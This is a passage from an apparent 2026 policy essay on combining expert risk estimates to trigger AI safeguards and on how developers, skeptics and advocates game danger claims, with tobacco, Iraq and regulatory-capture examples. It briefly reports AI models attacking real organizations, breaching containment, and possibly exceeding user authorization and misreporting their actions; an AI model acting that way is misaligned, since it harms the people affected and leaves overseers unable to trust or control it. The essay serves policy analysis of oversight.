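| Log-odds mean | 4.0% | Yes | Yes, barely |
| Median | 3.5% | Yes | No |
| Weights from tests of accuracy | 2.1% | Yes | No |

For the log-odds mean, analysts convert each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), average the results and convert back. The last row uses hypothetical weights from tests like Cooke's: 0.5 for one of the experts at 1%, 0.3 for the expert at 2%, 0.2 for the expert at 5%, and zero for everyone else. If the same weights had gone to the experts at 5%, 10% and 20%, the result would have been 9.5%.

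All four methods support the safeguard at the lower threshold. At the higher one, the decision depends on the method.

Real surveys also have gaps like this. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) cites a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

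The statistician Francis Galton preferred the median to the average, which he wrote "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in *Statistical Investigations*). In his best-known example, about 800 people entered a contest to guess the weight of an ox, and their median guess was within 1% of the true weight (Dietrich and List 2026, *Collective intelligence through aggregation*).

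The median is less suitable when the losses are lopsided. If the four most worried experts all raised their answers to 99%, the median would still be 3.5%. That change matters to someone deciding whether to buy a safeguard, because the expected loss would be much larger if those experts were right.

The best method depends on why the experts disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the mean is correct when one of several rival interpretations applies and nobody knows which. The log-odds mean is correct when, for example, everyone is repeating the same evidence. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) mentions a different argument for the log-odds mean, which is that it suits independent and well-calibrated judgments. But Tammet and colleagues find that when the evidence is independent, the correct method is to multiply the experts' odds and correct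 for their shared starting estimate. With these ten answers, that method would give about 0.5% if the starting estimate was 5%, and over 99.9% if it was 1%.

Experts who had seen the same test results and reasoned alike would give similar answers, so a range from 0.1% to 60% suggests that these ten have rival views of how AI models work. That favors the arithmetic mean over the log-odds mean. The arithmetic mean is also harder to distort, because one false answer among ten can move it by at most 10 percentage points, whereas an answer close enough to 0% or 100% can move the log-odds mean almost to that extreme.

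### Another round

Suppose the organizers of a Delphi survey show the experts each other's answers and ask again. The two lowest answers rise to 1% and the two highest fall to 20%. The median stays at 3.5%.

But the mean has fallen from 14.0% to 8.1%, and all ten answers are now above 0.4%. If the safeguard needed everyone's agreement at the lower threshold, it would have failed in the first round and would pass in the second. If officials used the mean, a $5 billion measure with a now-or-never threshold of 10% would have passed in the first round and would fail in the second. Convergence can therefore make cheap measures easier to adopt and expensive ones harder.

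### A sentence without a number

A panel writing a consensus report might find no probability that all ten experts accept. The experts could still agree on a sentence such as "The capability cannot be ruled out (low confidence)", even though the expert who estimated 0.1% might consider it a formality and the one who estimated 60% might consider it a warning.

The outcome then depends on the trigger's wording. The sentence is enough to trigger a safeguard that applies unless scientists can rule out the capability, but not one that applies once they consider the capability likely. If the safeguard applies above a probability of 3.8%, officials can't tell from the sentence whether it has been triggered.

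The EU's AI Act has a trigger worded between these extremes, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 90* page. A scientific panel may alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The ten experts' sentence would probably not meet this standard on its own, because being unable to rule something out is not a reason to suspect it. They would have to add the evidence that worried them. Even then, the Commission "may" investigate but doesn't have to.

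### Counting the experts

Officials could also skip the combined estimate and count how many experts gave estimates above the threshold. Nine of the ten estimates are above 0.4%, and five are above 3.8%.

A counting rule determines whose estimate decides the result. For example, if six experts must give estimates above the threshold, the result depends on whether the sixth-highest estimate is above it.

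| Experts who must be above the threshold | Deciding estimate | Safeguard at 0.4%? | Safeguard at 3.8%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a third (four) | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| A majority (six) | 2% | Yes | No |
| Nine | 0.5% | Yes | No |
| All ten | 0.1% | No | No |

If the rule requires unanimity, the expert who estimates 0.1% can block the safeguard even at the lower threshold. Unanimity is practically impossible in a large group. In Kauk's comparison, for example, about one in 20 researchers gave an answer at or near zero.

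However, the expert whose estimate is 0.1% may still agree that the capability is a real possibility. The experts could then agree unanimously on that point even though only nine of them think the safeguard is worth its cost.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets a third of the scientific panel's members authorize a request for information from a developer, but requires a majority for an alert. If the ten experts were such a panel and voted according to the 3.8% threshold, the five votes in favor would be enough for a request but one short of an alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed the real panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, so a request needs 20 votes and an alert needs 31. Requiring fewer votes for a request makes sense because answering questions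 costs a developer much less than most safeguards would.

That autumn, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment.

Majority votes can also contradict each other when a danger has several steps. Suppose three experts vote on whether a model gives expert laboratory advice, whether such advice would enable a novice to make a virus, and whether the model would therefore enable a novice to make one. The first expert accepts all three claims. The second accepts only the first claim, and the third accepts only the second claim. Both steps pass by two votes to one, but the conclusion fails by the same margin. Dietrich and List give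 a similar example about Arctic ice and prove that no reasonable rule avoids every problem of this kind. Whoever writes a trigger should specify in advance whether the votes on the steps or the vote on the conclusion will count.

### One dishonest answer

Now suppose that one of the ten experts misreports an estimate.

If the expert at 60% answers 99% instead, the mean rises from 14.0% to 17.9%, but the median doesn't change. The higher mean would justify an $8 billion measure, whose now-or-never threshold is 16%.

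Dietrich and List prove that nobody in an odd-numbered group can bring the median closer to their own honest estimate by giving a false answer, but this is possible in a group of ten. The two middle answers here are 2% and 5%, and the median is 3.5% only because analysts conventionally take the midpoint. If the expert at 5% answers 8%, the median rises to 5%, which is that expert's honest estimate and is above the higher threshold.

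An odd number of experts would close this gap, but the proof also assumes that people want the group's answer to be close to their own, which may not be true of someone with a stake in the decision. If the expert at 5% wants to avoid an expensive safeguard and answers 0.1%, the median falls from 3.5% to 1.5%. A $1 billion measure with a threshold of 2% would no longer look justified. Under a counting rule, the same lie would reduce the number of experts above 3.8% from five to four, still enough for a request that needs a third of the panel.

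Unanimity is easier still to defeat. A holdout doesn't need to invent a number and can simply refuse to agree.

### How the procedures compare

The procedures also differ in speed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a study that combined elicitation with a two-round Delphi. One ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, and the process took weeks or months.

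AI models can answer much faster, but they are a poor substitute for a divided panel. Kauk asked 241 language models the extinction question in one day. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models may largely be repeating what people have written about AI risk, including earlier surveys. A simulated panel would have few real skeptics, so its agreement would be weak evidence of what skeptics accept.

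| | Consensus report | Structured elicitation | Delphi survey | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | An agreed statement, sometimes with a confidence level | A probability or a range | The group's final answers, often reduced to a median | The number of experts above a threshold |
| Minority views | Can survive as low-confidence findings, or disappear in bargaining | Affect a mean, but may have little effect on a median or a weight of zero | Visible between rounds, but under pressure to conform | Each expert has one vote, however extreme the estimate |
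| Costs of delay | Can be described, but readers must weigh them | Left out of the estimate, but easy to apply afterward | Left out unless the organizers ask | Included in the threshold |
| Speed | Months for the AI reports, years for the IPCC | Weeks or months | Weeks or months | Possibly days, if a panel already exists and has the evidence |
| Easiest manipulation | Refusing to agree | Exaggerating, unless analysts use the median | Choosing the panel, or setting the cutoff after seeing the answers | Choosing the panel or the threshold |

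None of the three established procedures includes the costs of delay in its result. Somebody has to bring them in when choosing a measure.

### Separating the finding from the measure

The comparison favors having experts judge the danger and a different body decide in advance what to do about it, much as Birch proposes for sentience.

Before anyone tests a model, a regulator would publish a list of measures, each with an action threshold and the number of experts whose estimates must be above it. The threshold already accounts for the harm from delay and from a false alarm, so a simple majority is a sensible default. Requiring nine experts in ten would count the harm from false alarms twice. A different number might be justified if the experts were known to lean one way. Dietrich and List note that rules based on an answer higher or lower than the median can then be more accurate.

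A standing panel with an odd number of members, including known skeptics, would then examine the model. Each member would privately say whether ignoring the danger would be irresponsible and how likely the danger is. The panel would publish all the answers without names. Members could discuss the evidence and answer again, but the first answers would stay on the record. They could also write a joint statement explaining the evidence, but the trigger would depend on the count of answers, so nobody could block a measure by bargaining over the statement's wording.

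Members would know the thresholds, so a member with a stake in the result could answer just above or below them. The count limits the effect of such a lie to one vote.

Separating the two jobs works only if somebody has to respond to the finding. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum with no regulatory or enforcement powers, according to the panel's *FAQ*.

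The EU's arrangement is stronger because the AI Office has to deal with a complete alert within two weeks. But the European Commission's regulation lets the AI Office ask for more information, and the alert isn't complete until the panel provides it. The regulation also doesn't require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert without acting. A better rule would set a final deadline and require published reasons for any decision not to apply a measure whose trigger has been met.

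Under this design, the developer in the example would have to adopt the safeguard if the choice were now or never, because nine of the ten experts give estimates above 0.4%. If a test were coming, the threshold would be 3.8%, and only five experts give estimates above that, one short of a majority. The safeguard would then wait for the test, though the regulator could still demand information from the developer if it had set a lower threshold for doing so.

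## How claims of plausibility are gamed, and what limits it

Counting votes limits what one dishonest panel member can do, but most people with a stake in the result are not on the panel. They run the tests, pay for research, write the thresholds and talk to reporters. Once a finding that a danger is plausible leads to action, some of them gain if the panel makes that finding and others gain if it doesn't.

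| Who | What they may gain if the danger counts as possible | What they may gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Publicity for a powerful product, and a name for honesty | An earlier release and lower costs |
| Its rivals | A delay for the company ahead of them | No new safeguards on their own models |
| Large, established companies | Rules that small competitors can't afford | Freedom from those rules |
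| Advocates and researchers | Donations, grants and influence for those who warn | The same for those who campaign against regulation |
| Governments | More power over the industry | Faster growth and a lead over other countries |

Having an interest doesn't make someone wrong. It does affect how much their word is worth without other evidence.

### When a claim is informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why employers might care about degrees even if students learn nothing useful. If less able people find a degree harder to earn, having one is evidence of ability. By the same reasoning, warnings are informative only if false ones are harder or riskier to make than true ones.

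Suppose only the developer knows whether its new model is dangerous. Announcing that it is dangerous brings publicity worth $0.3 billion, but may also trigger a rule that requires the developer to adopt a safeguard costing $1 billion. The safeguard will save the developer $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers if the model is dangerous, and nothing if it is harmless. The rule might also apply to rivals, and hold them back enough to be worth $1.5 billion to the developer.

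| What follows the announcement | Developer's gain if the model is dangerous | Developer's gain if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity only | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Publicity and a safeguard | $1.3 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| Publicity, a safeguard and a burden on rivals | $2.8 billion | $0.8 billion |

The public learns something from an announcement only in the middle case, where a false one would lose the developer money. In the other two cases, the developer gains by announcing a danger whether or not it exists.

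Evidence that other people can check is useful whatever the speaker's motives. If a model breaks into a browser, an outside expert can repeat the attack. Outsiders find it much harder to check a company's statement that its researchers are worried.

Skeptics may instead hide their agreement that a danger is realistic. Narayanan and Kapoor had little to lose by agreeing that any AI system might be misaligned, because no rule depended on it. If agreeing would trigger a rule they opposed, they would have a reason to keep quiet, and their silence would be weaker evidence of what they believed. Suppose, for example, that 90% of skeptics who privately consider a danger realistic will admit it when no rule follows, but only 40% will when an unwelcome rule follows. Suppose also that, in both cases, 5% of those who don't consider it realistic say they do. If there is initially a 50% chance that a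 skeptic privately considers the danger realistic, a refusal to say so lowers that chance to about 10% in the first case, but only to about 39% in the second.

Collecting answers privately reduces this problem, and so does asking skeptics in advance what evidence would change their minds. A concession that goes against the speaker's interests deserves extra weight.

### Doubt as a product

Historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the best-known campaigns of denial in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In December 1953, after researchers produced tumors in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of American tobacco companies met in New York to plan a response. They only had to make the safety of smoking look unsettled, not prove it, and for decades they paid for research and publicity that did so. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product"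 in a 1969 memo.

Oreskes and Conway show that some of the same people later cast doubt on acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. One was the physicist Frederick Seitz, who had run a research program for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In a 2002 memo, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised politicians to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" at the center of the climate debate.

Stressing scientific uncertainty works well against a rule that waits for proof but badly against one that requires only agreement that a danger is possible, because someone who says the science is unsettled has admitted that the danger may be real. Tobacco companies made this admission in January 1954, when they ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, but also that no serious medical research should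 be "disregarded or lightly dismissed" because its results were inconclusive. If agreement that the danger was possible had been enough to require a warning label, the industry's own advertisement would have helped to justify one. American cigarette packs carried no warning label until 1966, and the first one said only that smoking "may be hazardous".

Deniers would adapt to a lower standard of proof. They could call the evidence speculation to make the danger seem merely possible, or accept the danger and attack the measure. Climate politics partly followed this pattern. Countries agreed in 1992 that uncertainty was no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures, which left opponents free to argue about cost. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or spare developing countries from new limits. A trigger based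 on possibility therefore moves the dispute toward costs. This is an improvement, because voters can judge costs better than they can judge ice-sheet models, but it doesn't ensure that anyone acts.

Few AI skeptics resemble tobacco executives. Many have no product to protect, and several have publicly conceded a good deal. Treating all skeptics as paid would also make the trigger useless, because it relies on agreement from sincere skeptics as evidence.

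### Tests that find nothing

A developer can avoid finding a danger by testing badly. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N, in which testers let a model try a task several times and keep the best result. Without it, testers can miss rare successes. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and began to keep track of such gaps. Nothing suggests that it tested badly on purpose, but someone who saw only the scores could not have known whether it had.

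Weak tests help a developer most under a rule-in standard. Under a rule-out standard, a weak test shouldn't clear the model, but the developer is often the one who decides whether a test was strong enough.

Companies can also admit that something happened but play down what it means. Anthropic at first blamed a setup error for the incidents in which its models attacked real organizations. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave Congress a similar explanation in a letter, which it later walked back. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic overturned the reassuring explanation by running further experiments, but a company that wanted to keep such an explanation could choose not to run them.

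### Iraq's weapons and the one percent doctrine

People who want a strong measure can exaggerate a danger instead. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The CIA thought aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed. The classified assessment recorded such dissents, but the public version dropped many of the caveats and did not name the agencies that disagreed. The United States invaded in March 2003. American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

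In 2002 it was reasonable to think that Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction, because it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, hidden a biological program and obstructed inspectors. Many opponents of the war accepted this. The mistake was using that possibility to justify an invasion. A presidential commission found in 2005 that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by looking for evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. This amounted to a rule-out standard, and no government can prove that it has hidden nothing. Such a standard can be sensible when it triggers a classifier or closer inspections, but here officials used it to support a war. UN inspectors, who had returned in November 2002, were already testing the claim and asking for a few more months.

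In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response". A 1% chance of a nuclear attack justifies a lot of effort, but treating it as a certainty makes every measure against it look a hundred times more valuable than it is.

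Carpenter and colleagues consider how the same mistake could arise in their own proposal, in which one team writes disaster scenarios and insurance underwriters quantify them. They define a *red line event* as one whose expected loss would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay the adoption of AI. Estimates inflated by anxiety could cause a scenario to be wrongly classified as a red line event. In their model, this is more likely early in the process, because each new scenario changes the running estimate less as scenarios accumulate.

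Suppose that a regulator averages the expected losses across scenarios and sets the red line at $2 billion a year. Somebody inflates one scenario to $10 billion, while each of the others is $0.5 billion. With five scenarios in total, the average is $2.4 billion, which crosses the line. With twenty, it is just under $1 billion. But averaging would dilute a real catastrophe in the same way, so the regulator should also look at the worst scenarios one by one.

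Carpenter and colleagues rely mainly on separating the storytellers, who imagine disasters, from the underwriters, who estimate how likely they are. A skeptical underwriter can give a nerve-gas attack on a subway a very low probability even if a storyteller finds it gripping. This fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the storytellers. It should work better when the underwriters have to sell insurance at the prices they calculate, because they lose customers if they overestimate the risk and lose money on claims if they underestimate it. Carpenter and colleagues also warn regulators not to choose the most restrictive response just because an exercise ended with the end of the world. A fair exercise would consider what people would do to limit the disaster.

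### Danger as advertising

When a developer calls its model dangerous, it also implies that the model is powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a system that wrote passable text, because it feared misuse. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics now say much the same of Anthropic. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) calls existential risk the company's marketing department, and points out that Amodei's first essay on slowing down, in September 2026, came within days of other alarming statements from the company and its staff. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf thinks Amodei's concern may be genuine but doesn't want to depend on it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Anthropic was winning the race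 it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He adds in a newsletter about that article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale.

Amodei's account gives the critics some support. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He sees this as a way to make competitors behave better, and it may well be one. But a company whose reputation for caution helps it recruit scarce researchers also benefits from warning of danger.

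Amodei answers that acting on its views has cost Anthropic money. In an October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he listed examples, including strict filtering of biological questions, delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. Calvin had cited nine actions as evidence to the contrary, including computing deals worth $500 billion and the end of Anthropic's commitment to pause. Amodei regards the deals as ordinary business and defends ending the commitment as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's examples were costly, but suspects that other considerations forced some of them.

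Costly choices, such as turning customers away, are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, because a company that was only pretending would have less reason to make them. They are weaker evidence that the danger is real, since sincere people can be mistaken. Similarly, the Anthropic researcher who resigned that September with a public warning showed conviction by giving up a well-paid job, but anyone deciding on a measure still needs to see the evidence behind the warning.

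Late that month OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, including whether the model stayed within what users had authorized and accurately reported what it had done. Withholding a finished product costs a company more than issuing a warning, so it is a better signal of concern. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from outside researchers, who mostly welcomed the decision but wanted more than the company's word. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that nobody would debate whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. He added that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

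Fazl Barez of Oxford called the halt great news, but said outsiders needed a way to find out how OpenAI had made the decision. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the cause. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that the more companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see", and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

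### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or part of it, shapes regulation for its own benefit. The most persistent accuser in AI is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

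Sacks repeated the charge when Amodei outlined his proposed law at the end of November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his objection that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use. His argument about fixed costs is sound. If risk assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would pay 0.04% of it, while a startup with revenue of $40 million would pay half of its revenue. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that the largest developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a certification process requires.

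Amodei's defenders have several answers. According to Lawfare, he has repeatedly said that the rules should be lighter for smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. Fortune (2026) replied to an earlier version of the charge that many industries thrive under safety regulation. VandeHei and Allen note that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. This last answer is awkward for Amodei, because a law would have to cover such models to address the danger, and covering them would impose the costs that Sacks describes.

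The details of a rule are a better guide to regulatory capture than anyone's motives. A mandatory wait before a new frontier model can be used to help build the next one would mainly slow the companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic. Anthropic has also begun a shorter wait of its own and postponed training its next model, before any law required its rivals to do the same. These parts of the plan don't look like an attempt to crush startups, though a company in the lead may lose less from a general slowdown than those trying to catch up.

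A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices, and that leaked in October, was easier to criticize. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He has a point, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would avoid this, but it would also exempt models that were once covered and are still just as dangerous.

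Safety advocates attacked the same draft for requiring too little. Mowshowitz thought it might be worse than no bill, because it would override much of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out things the company wanted in a final law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people circulate a bill to show what they are asking for. If he is right about its effects, the bill would have favored large developers mainly by protecting them from stricter rules, a kind of capture that Sacks did not emphasize.

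Sacks has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether he was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry. It asked the same about Anthropic, which was raising and spending billions on a technology it said it feared.

In September 2026 Sacks told the developers to slow down if they were worried and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). It is fair to ask companies to show that they believe their warnings by giving something up. But if Karnofsky is right that a pause by one company would do little good, a company's unwillingness to slow down without the others doesn't prove that its warnings are false.

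Sacks prefers product liability to official approval of models. Liability makes false reassurance expensive, because a company that denies a danger has to pay if the harm occurs. But it works poorly for the largest harms, because a developer with $200 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, whether the damage is $300 billion or $30 trillion, and courts might not survive a catastrophe.

### Moving the line

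A company that writes its own trigger can also change it. Anthropic did so on May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Its security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, objected that a company should not weaken its safety policy at the last minute so that it can comply. Anthropic disclosed the change and called it a minor revision, but its page of policy updates gives no reason for it. One reasonable defense is that theft by employees who work with a model's weights every day is the hardest to prevent, and a standard that nobody can meet provides no protection. That defense would have been more convincing if Anthropic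 had made it months earlier, before a model was waiting for release. Outsiders also could not tell how many employees the exception covered.

The release of Opus 4 exposed another change. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time a model reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that it had not done so in the promised form. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old system and that its current policy did set thresholds for ASL-4. It had not published the tests for early warning signs that it originally promised. A spokesperson denied that the company could change the policy whenever it liked, saying that the chief executive and another senior official have to propose changes and the board has to approve them. This procedure can prevent careless changes, but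 it involves no one outside the company.

Some companies' policies let them loosen their requirements depending on what rivals do. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind is vaguer in its February 2025 framework, saying that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones. Anthropic's older policy had a comparable escape clause.

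Such clauses make some sense, because a safeguard prevents less harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if each company may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful developer can weaken everyone's. A company that finds its own safeguards expensive also has a reason to describe a rival's model as dangerous. OpenAI's conditions limit this more than Google DeepMind's wording does, but OpenAI still decides whether it has met them.

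### Criteria, disclosure and adversaries

Written criteria make it harder to choose a standard after seeing the result, but they don't stop anyone from rewriting the criteria, as the May 2025 footnote shows. Companies could largely fix this with a rule that weakened criteria don't apply to any model they have already begun to test.

Expiry dates are meant to stop a temporary precaution from becoming permanent, but renewal can become a habit. The US Congress gave 16 of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A developer could also stall until a measure lapsed. It would be better to require the expert panel to vote again before each renewal, and to extend the measure automatically if the developer has withheld evidence the panel needs.

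Disclosing a conflict of interest lets listeners discount a claim, but they tend to discount too little. In experiments published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the listeners did not correct for it enough. Disclosure also works only for claims made in public, because outsiders have little chance to weigh a company's interests when it warns an official privately. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amazon raised its concerns with the Trump administration through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about the rollout of Mythos because large banks planned to use the model.

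The burden of proof could move with the evidence. Whoever alleges a danger would first have to give evidence for each step from the AI system to the harm. The developer would then have to show that its model was below the threshold, and if it made a strong case, the burden would return to the critics. Under such a rule, tobacco companies could not have waited decades for proof, and the absence of weapons in the places that inspectors searched would have counted in Iraq's favor. But the parties would argue about when the burden had moved, and AI developers hold most of the evidence, so the rule needs a neutral body to apply it and a duty on developers to hand over their test results.

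A panel of opponents can expose weak arguments if it includes both sides. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside hawks, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of the Soviet Union's aims and weapons. Team B found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way to detect submarines without using sound, and suggested that they might have deployed one in secret. No opposing team was assigned to challenge Team B's reasoning. Even a balanced panel can't examine evidence it hasn't been given, and it may turn an obscure technical question into a contest between camps.

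### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problem of missing evidence by working inside a company with much of the access its employees have. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's own reports aren't enough, even at hundreds of pages, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

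In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

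These evaluators make it much harder for a company to rig a test or hide a bad result. They can also correct an exaggerated warning, because they can see whether the evidence supports it. The main weakness is redaction. After Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October review of automated research, readers had to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models, but readers still can't check for themselves. Delay could matter as much as redaction, because developers can settle such questions within weeks, as OpenAI did with Astra. A warning held back for a month might arrive after the decision it should have influenced.

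The agreed scope of an evaluation can also exclude the most worrying work, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid harsh criticism. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Karpf objects that bank examiners matter only because a government can impose serious penalties. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI similarly says that the referee has to be separate from the players.

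Even legal powers are not enough if nobody uses them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve later admitted that its staff had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

A law could require embedded evaluation, as Amodei proposes, and let a regulator choose the evaluators so that they don't depend on the company's goodwill. Evaluators could send the regulator an unredacted copy of every report on the day they finish it, and state in the public version whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's conclusion. Companies could then protect trade secrets without withholding warnings from the people who have to act on them.
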